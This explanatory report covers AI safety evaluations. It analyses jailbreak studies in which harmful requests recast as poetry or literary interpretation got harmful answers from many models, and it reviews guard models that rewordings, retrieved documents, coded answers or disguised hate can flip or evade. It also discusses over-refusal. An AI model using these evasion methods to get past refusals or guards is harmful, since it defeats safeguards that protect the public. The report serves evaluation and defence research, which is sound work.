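A platform that acts too broadly against extremist styles also removes the work of people who oppose extremists. In August 2023, a Dutch cartoonist posted a drawing on Facebook of three Taliban men using a car crusher on a group of women, with an "oppress-o-meter" beside it. Meta removed it under its policy on dangerous organisations, although the cartoon plainly condemned the Taliban. The company restored it only after the Oversight Board took up the appeal (Oversight Board, *Cartoon showing Taliban oppression against women*, 2024).

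The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a cartoon that imitated the crest of Colombia's national police and showed officers beating a man. A user posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. Meta removed the post 16 months later, when it had three views and no reports, because the cartoon matched one that a Meta reviewer had wrongly added to a bank of known files for criminal organisations.

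Meta rejected the user's appeal but changed its reason, now saying that the cartoon broke the rule against inciting violence. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong. Almost everyone else who appealed over the cartoon had won, and those successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later.

As a safeguard, Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding a file to this bank. The matching software worked as designed and found copies of a picture that people had misjudged. Quicker checks after successful appeals could have limited the damage, but a better classifier would not have prevented it. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* says the company began testing a tool that uses appeals to find wrongly banked files.

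The same mistake with a popular tune could affect far more people, since every dance video that used it would match. Meta would not let the Board publish the number of Colombian removals. Meta also did not measure the accuracy of its matching banks separately for each policy, so even the company could not tell whether they made more mistakes with political cartoons than with other content.

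## Whether language models still refuse when a request changes genre

Changing the genre of a harmful request works if the language model understands the request and answers it instead of refusing.

### How a refusal differs from a classifier's verdict

A refusal is a language model's trained decision not to answer. Unlike a classifier, the model that makes this decision is also the one that would write the harmful answer.

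A platform can change a classifier's threshold at any time, but refusals have no threshold, so to make a model stricter its developer has to train it further or change its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. A refusal can also be partial or reveal too much. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, when the model refused to help with coordinated fake posting, it sometimes explained why in enough detail to help a user anticipate how platforms detect such posting. Older models' refusals were more uniform. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, counted 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, 72% of them identical.

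Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. The equivalent of over-blocking is over-refusal, when a model declines a harmless request.

### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of genre in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and had a language model rewrite them in five literary and scholarly genres. The requests cover 15 kinds of harm, including violent crime, weapons, defamation and bad financial advice. Each of 31 models received its requests one at a time, with no follow-up. Three AI judges labelled each answer safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people reviewed unclear cases.

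The attack success rate was about 4% for the original requests and about 55% for the recast ones. It ranged from about 37% to 65% depending on the genre. (The paper's own totals differ by up to a percentage point, so these figures are rounded.)

| Model | Recast requests that got a harmful answer |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
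| gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% |

The average rate by provider ranged from 16.7% for Anthropic to above 65% for several companies. Models from the same provider can differ widely. OpenAI's 42% average combines 30% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for its smaller version with 56% and 60% for two models whose weights anyone can download. Even Anthropic's rate rose by 14 points when the requests changed form.

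The increase appeared in every kind of harm. Galisai and colleagues also sort the requests into three risk categories from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The rates for these categories were 57%, 56% and 55%, so their order means little, although the researchers stress that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had the highest. The name "Cyber offence" can mislead, because that category contains only requests about intellectual property and privacy. Its rate is weak evidence of how often models help with hacking.

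### Style, task or both

The recast requests also give the model a new task, which is to interpret the text. Galisai and colleagues added this task deliberately to exploit two weaknesses. One is mismatched generalisation, where safety training does not cover an unfamiliar kind of input. The other is what Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives", a conflict between following the user's instructions and following a safety rule. A model could therefore answer because it did not connect the unfamiliar text with harm, or because it did and carried out the task anyway.

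Separating the two explanations would take four versions of each request. The benchmark has results for two.

| | Direct request | Request inside a new task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prose | About 4% | Not tested |
| New genre | Not tested | About 55% |

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, an earlier study of 25 models, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the effect of style alone. They turned requests from the same source as the newer benchmark's into verse without adding an interpretive task, and the attack success rate rose from about 8% to 43%. Style therefore probably matters by itself. But the five models that appear in both studies all had higher rates in the newer benchmark, by 12 to 47 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.6% on verse to 25.5%. The added task may explain much of that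 gap, although the genres and two of the three judges also changed.

Some of the rise might come from rewording the requests, regardless of genre. The original requests are explicit and resemble the examples that developers use to train refusals, so the 4% figure may make the models look safer than they are. Testing paraphrases in ordinary prose would show how much of the increase comes from unfamiliar wording alone.

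The rewritten requests may also be less clear than the originals. Galisai and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep the harmful goal, but they don't describe having people check that it did. If a request became vague, a general, harmless answer might be the right one.

### How harmful the answers were

Each answer was labelled either safe or unsafe, so a complete set of instructions counted the same as a few useful suggestions. Nobody tested whether the answers were accurate, or whether they contained anything a web search would not find. The highest rate, 69%, was for advice about elections, where an unsafe answer is usually less dangerous than one about weapons. The 55% figure measures how often models failed to refuse properly, and is a poor guide to how much real help an attacker would get.

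The judges' instructions probably pushed the figure up. The judges saw the answer but not the request, and had to choose "unsafe" whenever they were uncertain. An answer counted as safe only if it refused, at least implicitly, so an answer that discussed a strange text without giving away anything harmful could fail to qualify.

This kind of error would affect recast requests more than plain ones. Suppose that 1,000 recast requests produce 300 refusals, 500 harmful answers and 200 harmless discussions of the text. If the judges mislabel half of the discussions, the attack success rate is 60% instead of 50%. If 1,000 plain requests produce 960 refusals and 40 harmful answers, there are no discussions to mislabel, and the rate stays at 4%. (These numbers are invented.)

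Human review may not have corrected much of this. Three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so an answer would reach a person only if a judge returned no usable label or someone flagged it as uncertain. Galisai and colleagues do not report how many answers people reviewed or how often they agreed with the judges. All three judges were also among the 31 models tested, and one, DeepSeek V3.2, had written the recast requests. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results.

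In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues collected 2,100 human labels on 600 answers and found strong agreement with a similar panel of AI judges, which is somewhat reassuring. They also acknowledge that AI judges tend to call too many answers unsafe. Judging errors would have to be enormous to produce the whole rise from 4% to 55%, but they could easily account for several percentage points of it, and more for models that often answer without refusing.

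The benchmark also contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused to interpret any unusual text would score perfectly, even though it would be useless to literature students. Anthropic's low rates could reflect better recognition of harm, more caution about odd texts, or both.

### Whether guard models stood in front

Galisai and colleagues sent their requests through each provider's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. A provider can put a guard model there too, so an apparent refusal may be a separate classifier blocking the request or the answer.

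*You Shouldn't Have Asked* used Claude Opus 4.8 to label other models' refusals, and in five cases the provider's content filter returned a refusal instead of a label. Anyone counting refusals automatically could have attributed those five to the model.

In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no harmful answers to the recast requests about weapons, compared with a rate of 57% across all models. Anthropic says that it runs real-time classifiers on models it treats as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, including Sonnet 4.6, so a classifier may partly explain Sonnet's result. The published percentages also imply that each Claude model received only about 45 of these requests, so a true rate of several per cent could still have produced a zero.

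This makes the providers hard to compare. A commercial model's low rate could reflect both its own refusals and guard models, while a downloadable model may have run without a guard. If guards did block some requests, the commercial models' own refusals were weaker than the table suggests. A finished chatbot, however, may be better protected than the table suggests, because it may have more safeguards than the API.

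Galisai and colleagues argue that probably no provider performs well enough to guarantee compliance with European robustness requirements. Their results are a good reason to ask providers for evidence, but a provider controls misuse with its whole system. If a model often fails to refuse, a separate guard may still catch most of the harmful answers. The benchmark did not separate the model's behavior from the guard's, so it cannot show whether a provider complies.

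### Attention patterns in one model

A weakness in refusal should leave some trace inside the model. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights. The model gave harmful answers to 10% of 1,197 requests in prose and 47% of 1,200 versions in verse.

The researchers first tested which feature of poetry was responsible. Using 30 pairs of requests, they removed one poetic device at a time from poems that had worked and added it to prose that the model had refused. On average, each change altered the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme turned five of the 30 poems into refusals, and adding it got harmful answers from seven of the 30 prose requests. However, the researchers attribute those seven answers to the rhymes having displaced some of the explicit vocabulary.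 They conclude that no single poetic device is necessary or sufficient, and that the effects of irregular style and wording add up.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Changing the vocabulary was the only edit that consistently changed the outcome, which fits the shortcut-learning account. The experiment did not include neutral edits, so some of the 16% could come from the model's ordinary sensitivity to any change. With only 30 pairs, the true effect of removing rhyme could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%.

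The second part of the study measured attention, the different weights a language model gives to earlier tokens (words or parts of words) as it writes each new one. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded these weights for the first 50 tokens of every answer and condensed them into 72 numbers. The numbers describe how much attention went to each of six kinds of token in the request, at three stages of the answer and in four groups of the model's layers. The six kinds include figurative language, harmful content and punctuation.

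Finally, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict two things from the 72 numbers.

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether the request was verse or prose | 98.5% | 50% |
| Whether the answer to a prose request was harmful | 67% | 50% |
| Whether the answer to a verse request was harmful | 66% | 53% |

The model's attention differed sharply between verse and prose but was only weakly related to whether the answer was harmful. Sorokoletova and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects the literary form, but that this detection is not connected to its safety behaviour.

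The first of those claims may sound stronger than it is, because the verse requests were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose ones and punctuation was among the strongest signals the probe used. A probe could therefore tell the two forms apart with very little information about poetry. The result is still evidence against the idea that the model processes a poem the same way as prose.

The weak link to harmful answers has at least two possible explanations. The model may produce refusals mainly outside the attention mechanism, in parts the study did not examine, or the researchers may have lost the useful signal when they reduced a huge set of weights to 72 numbers. They acknowledge both limits, and that they tested a single model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Large commercial models that reason before answering could behave differently.

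As a follow-up experiment, Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest looking for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to processing poetry, then weakening it while the model handles a harmful poem. If the model refused more often, that would be causal evidence that a probe cannot provide.

### Tests of newer models

The benchmark covers models that were current in spring 2026. Developers have released several generations since, and their system cards, which describe tests run before a model's release, contain some related evidence.

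The card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is the most relevant. Anthropic tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the extra safeguards it uses in production. The model's answers were harmless 96.3% of the time through the API and 98.5% of the time with the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot. It refused 0.09% and 0.47% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, respectively. In several areas, the failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or role play. Genre therefore still affected a model newer than any in the benchmark, but Anthropic gives no separate failure rate for these requests, so the size of the effect is unknown.

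The 96.3% also can't be compared with the benchmark's results for earlier Claude models, because Anthropic used its own requests and grading, and most of the requests were not disguised as literature. Anthropic had already been looking for harder tests, and the system card for Opus 4.6 lists "experimental, higher-difficulty evaluations".

Newer models do not always do better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, adds safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which may still block a user who gets past the model's own refusal.

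OpenAI has put more effort into training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports tests of the model alone, without its production classifiers, on adversarial requests about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the requests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. This is a sensible way to test generalisation, because a model that had only memorised known attacks should do worse on that half. Some requests may well have used unusual genres, but OpenAI describes them by type of risk, not style.

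OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests designed to be difficult, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of being refused, Astra would refuse all of ten attempts only 41% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that recognises one version of a request may recognise the next. OpenAI's tests with longer conversations account for persistence by counting a model as successful only if it avoids a harmful answer in every attempt, and Astra improved on earlier models there too.

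Other developers can run the humanities benchmark. Inspect Evals' *AHB* page lists it in a British government collection of AI safety tests as an external project whose code users should review first. Repeating it on the newest models would be more informative with the missing versions added: ordinary prose with the new task, the new genres without it, and harmless requests in both. The added requests would have to stay private, because a developer could train a model on published ones and raise its score without improving how it handles other genres.

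## Guard models that screen what an AI system reads and writes

A guard model is separate from the language model it protects, so a developer can retrain the guard or adjust its threshold without changing the language model.

### Where a guard sits and how it reaches a verdict

Input screening checks a request before the model answers. It can stop a harmful request at that point, but the guard has to predict from the request alone what kind of answer would follow. Output screening checks the answer. Whole-exchange screening scores the answer together with the request, which matters if the answer uses terms defined only in the request.

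Developers use names like "output guard" loosely. Some output guards receive only the answer, while others also receive the request, with an instruction to judge only whether the answer is safe.

Most guards are language models further trained on labelled examples. Software places the text in a template that describes the task, and the guard calculates how likely the next word is to be "safe" or "unsafe". The system uses this probability as a score and compares it with a threshold. Some guards update their score while the answer is still being written. Others work through a written policy before giving a verdict.

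### Rewordings that flip the verdict

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how much a guard model's verdict depends on wording. They tested a larger and a smaller version of each of three open guards: Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, one of the implicit-hate datasets that Shukla and colleagues sent through Twitch's filter. The same model then reworded each answer and discarded any rewording it judged to have a different meaning.

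Each guard scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold between the two verdicts. The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one rewording changes the verdict. Pinneri and Louizos divided the answers into three groups by the guard's score for the original answer and calculated the rate for each group.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
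|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The large gap between the first and last columns may rest on very few answers in the first. The paper does not give the group sizes, but Granite Guardian 2B's unrounded rate of 35.71% equals 5 out of 14, and ShieldGemma 2B's 53.12% fits 17 out of 32. Rates of 50%, 60% and 75% could come from as few as two, five and four answers. If 5 out of 14 is right, Granite Guardian 2B's true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%, so the first column is no basis for ranking the guards. The safe group must be far larger, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 answers.

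The flip rate also rises with the number of rewordings, because one changed verdict is enough to count as a flip. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, ten rewordings would produce a flip rate of about 40%. Selection probably adds to the contrast, because the guards seem to have rated nearly all the answers safe. A very low score may therefore reflect an odd choice of words, and a new wording would then tend to score closer to the rest. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so some flips from unsafe to safe may have corrected a mistake.

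Some rewordings also changed the meaning. Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second sentence allows authorized people in. When Qwen, at its basic setting, labeled two sentences from a standard set of pairs as having the same meaning, it was right only 64% of the time. Most pairs in that set differ in meaning, so Qwen was probably right more often about deliberate rewordings, but one bad rewording is enough to count as a flip.

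Pinneri and Louizos avoided these problems with a smaller test, for which they wrote a set of refusals by hand and checked that they all meant the same. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Neither sentence contains anything harmful, so the second result is over-blocking, perhaps triggered by the word "unsafe".

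### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give rewordings of the same answer similar scores. The method, a form of consistency training, needs no human labels:

1. The guard scores an answer and all its rewordings.
2. A formula combines these scores into one target for the whole set.
3. Training adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance between the individual scores and the target.
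4. The process repeats for every set, in four passes, and changes only a small number of added weights.

The choice of formula matters a great deal. Suppose a guard gives five versions of a hateful answer scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. (These scores are invented.)

| Formula | Target | Verdict the guard learns |
|---|---:|---|
| Mean | 0.51 | Safe |
| Median | 0.30 | Unsafe |
| Skew-aware | 0.20 | Unsafe |

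The skew-aware formula first converts each score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. It then uses the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, as here, the target is the 25th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile, which is also slightly cautious. If a few versions score much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. Using the 75th percentile can be a mistake, because the low scores may come from the only wordings in which the guard detected the harm.

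Training towards the plain mean made the guards more lenient, probably because answers with low scores often had rewordings with high ones, which pulled the average up, while answers with high scores rarely had rewordings that pulled it down. Scores drifted upwards, and for some guards no answer remained in the confidently unsafe group. A low flip rate doesn't show that a guard works, since a guard that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by roughly 1% with either the mean or the median.

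The next table shows what happened with the skew-aware target. It splits the answers at 0.5, where the verdict changes.

| Guard | Flip rate, rated unsafe | Flip rate, rated safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
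| Granite Guardian 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Pinneri and Louizos report that the average flip rate fell by about 58%, from 36% to 15%. That average weights the three confidence groups equally, although one of them may contain only a few answers. At the 0.5 threshold, flips became rarer among answers rated unsafe but more common among answers rated safe for five of the six guards. If many more answers were rated safe than unsafe, as seems likely, the total number of answers with a flip may have risen. Among 2,000 answers rated safe, ShieldGemma 2B's change would raise the number with a flip from 17 to about 71.

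A comparison in the paper's appendix shows how misleading the grouped average can be. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that can move scores towards the middle, cannot change any verdict at the 0.5 threshold. Yet it cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 30% to 1%, only by moving answers from one group to another.

Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all six (the paper's figure of 2.5% is a relative increase). Part of the gain could come from the guards becoming more cautious overall, which a lower threshold might also achieve. ShieldGemma was still wrong on more than half of the benchmark, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

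### Shakespeare, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk

Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the training carried over to new styles by rewording answers as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which appeared in the training. The table lists all flip rates before and after training.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58% → 37% | 84% → 75% | 6% → **10%** |
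| Llama Guard 3 1B | 85% → 27% | 91% → 82% | 13% → **17%** |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20% → 17% | 69% → **72%** | 19% → **27%** |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27% → 17% | 88% → 78% | 49% → 30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42% → 18% | 84% → 56% | 10% → 4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% → 25% | 91% → 56% | 12% → 10% |

The results only partly support Pinneri and Louizos's conclusion that the improvement generalises. Fourteen of the 18 rates fell, but the four in bold rose, including two of the three for Granite Guardian 8B. Three of the four increases are in the confidently safe column, so half the guards became less stable on what is probably the largest group.

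Before training, the new styles flipped 20–85% of verdicts on answers rated confidently unsafe, about the same range as ordinary rewordings. They flipped 6–49% of verdicts on answers rated confidently safe, while ordinary rewordings flipped less than 1%. Compared with ordinary rewording, an unusual style therefore made the guards far more likely to flag an answer they had passed, but not clearly more likely to pass one they had flagged.

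Pirate talk therefore seems to have helped evaders little more than a plain paraphrase did, and someone who writes that way for fun might well get blocked. However, the unsafe groups are again tiny, and a small model's Shakespearean rewrites may not preserve the meaning. Some of the flips to "unsafe" may also have been correct detections of hostility, since the prompts came from a hate speech dataset.

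### Harmless documents next to a harmful request

A guard's verdict can change even when nobody rewords the message. Many AI systems look up documents and add them to a request before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how the added documents affect three versions of Llama Guard and two general reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, instructed to act as guards.

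One study tested guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts, from 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. In a second test, the guards judged about 54,000 answers, and adding the passages to the request changed 8.4% of the verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

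Encyclopaedic passages changed about 14% of verdicts on harmless requests that looked dangerous, and two thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. Such text therefore seems to push input guards towards "safe", much as a friendly word lowered the scores of early toxicity classifiers. A single passage produced most of the effect, and random passages also changed many verdicts.

General remedies helped little. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the number of flips for several of them, but for four of the five input guards it raised the share of flips that went from right to wrong.

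This evidence concerns the text around a harmful request rather than the request's genre, but it may help explain why literary requests work. Placing a harmful request inside an essay or a textual analysis also surrounds it with harmless text.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its best-known guards to stop its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals.

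A language model writes requests and answers for each item on the list. The researchers then create variants of these examples through translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak methods, and train the guards on the results. This addresses mismatched generalisation because the guards learn from the same content in many forms.

The system has two guards. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes the threshold. In a simulation with 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, about 1% revealed something harmful before the guard stopped them.

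In the first big test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None succeeded, but the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to release it.

An improved version is much more practical. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more. The attempts included rewordings by language models, ciphers and translations, but the overall rate doesn't measure how well the guards handled verse or role play.

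The guard that checked answers did even better on unseen disguises than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. A disguise that is new to the input guard may still lead to a familiar kind of answer, and jailbreaks that confuse the model tend to produce strange answers, which look more suspicious.

The most successful attempts against the prototype often reworded the question so that it seemed innocent. Sharma and colleagues think the automatic grading overrated the usefulness of many of the resulting answers because it rewarded long answers full of general knowledge.

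### Scoring the whole exchange

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the earlier design. Users could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model answer in figurative or coded language that made sense only alongside the request. The output guard did not receive the request, so it could not tell what such an answer meant.

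The new design scores the request and answer together as the model writes, using two stages to save money. First, a small probe scores the exchange using the protected model's internal activations, so it costs almost nothing to run. If that score is high enough, a larger guard also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the larger guard.

The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

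| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single whole-exchange guard and refuses 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare that rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before they began scoring whole exchanges.

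The four robustness rates in the table are uncertain because they are based on only 13, two, five and one serious weaknesses. The final system had one weakness in 198,000 attempts, so its true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is worse than the rate for the oldest design. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

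Cunningham and colleagues expect a guard to recognise metaphors and code words more easily when it also reads the request. This is plausible and consistent with their results, but they did not measure it separately.

### Guards that reason from a written policy

Constitutional Classifiers learn their rules in training, so changing the rules means generating new examples and training again. A policy-reasoning guard, such as OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard, instead receives the rules along with each text. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the software supplies the policy as a system message, and the model writes out its reasoning and finishes with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* says the model can classify requests, answers or whole chats.

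A policy like this can include instructions for handling a genre such as satire. One of the ready-made policies OpenAI has published to protect teenagers covers romantic or violent role play. Such instructions may not work as intended, however. In Chance and Chang's experiment, adding a sentence about reclaimed slurs to ShieldGemma's policy had much the same effect as raising its threshold.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) contains the main test results. In one test, the model had to apply several policies to each text, and OpenAI counted the model as correct on a text only if every verdict was right.

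| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no extra training | 32.5% | 0.80 | 0.77 |

A score of 46% is better than it sounds, because a guard that judged five policies independently, with 86% accuracy on each, would get all five right only 47% of the time. But F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one number, so these figures don't show how much harmless content the guards would block. OpenAI reports no test of style shifting. The report's jailbreak results come from using the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against.

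OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects with few labelled examples, where speed matters less. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and that reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing power. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches.

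To save compute, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning guard checks. The reasoning guard is meant to catch disguised violations that smaller classifiers miss, but it cannot catch those they don't pass on. If the classifiers select half of the disguised violations and the reasoning guard catches 90% of those, the system catches only 45%. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting the threshold of its first-stage classifier low, so almost every known attack reaches the second stage.

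### Clear instructions and disguised hate

Output screening should work much better against dangerous instructions than against hate or propaganda, though this is an inference from these papers' results, not a claim made in any of them.

Even if a user asks for instructions in verse, a useful answer has to be clear enough to give the materials and steps, or at least let the user work them out. A guard that checks the answer can therefore catch it whatever the style of the request. When a literary request gets past a model's own refusal, the answers that would help an attacker should be the easiest for an output guard to recognise.

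An attacker can also try to disguise the model's answer, but this can make the answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks that fragmented the question and obscured the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A guard that scores the whole exchange also has the information the user needs to decode the answer, so the user's usual advantage of having more context than the guard largely disappears.

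The argument has limits. The two jailbreaks reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and a better one might reduce it very little. An expert may need only a hint, and a patient user can split a project into questions that each have a harmless answer. The guard also needs enough subject knowledge to distinguish a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry.

A hateful joke is different because the text itself does the harm. The user wants an indirect answer, so disguise doesn't make the joke less useful and may make it more useful. The audience, rather than anything in the exchange, supplies what the joke leaves unsaid. A guard that checks the joke therefore faces the same problem as a social platform's classifier.

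*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It used software to rewrite each of 4,745 hateful posts as a reasonable-sounding argument for the same conclusion. A second version of each argument also replaced the group's name with a vaguer phrase, and a third turned it into a social media post that only hinted at the hostility. The table shows how often three guards and a general reasoning model flagged each version.

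| Model | Original | Argument | Group disguised | Hostility hinted at |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82% | 61% | 37% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71% | 17% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 58% | 28% | 71% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79% | 49% | 29% | 11% |

The three guards' average detection rate fell from 70% to 18%. Reasoning did not prevent the fall, since gpt-oss-20b dropped to 11%. OpenAI made the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model from gpt-oss-20b, but Su and colleagues did not test the safeguard version itself.

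These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The rewriting software rejected drafts that failed an external safety filter, so the remaining texts had already passed one filter. Human judges found a hostile message in only 64% of the texts they checked from the last version. Even so, a guard that agreed with the judges would have flagged about 64%, far more than 18%. The main test included no harmless texts, so it can't show whether Qwen3Guard did better because it can tell harmful texts from harmless ones or because it tends to flag everything.

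Another model, Qwen3-4B, flagged 23% of the hardest version, but 92% when Su and colleagues added the unstated premise to the text. This is not surprising, since the premise is openly hostile, but it shows that the model could recognise the hate once the text stated what the audience would normally fill in.

Screening jokes also involves a trade-off between missing hate and over-blocking. *Harm or Humor* (2026) reports that language models often labelled implicitly harmful humour as safe. One Arabic model, ALLaM, caught 92% of the implicit cases and 98% of the explicit ones, but its overall accuracy was only 56%, which suggests that it also flagged many harmless jokes.

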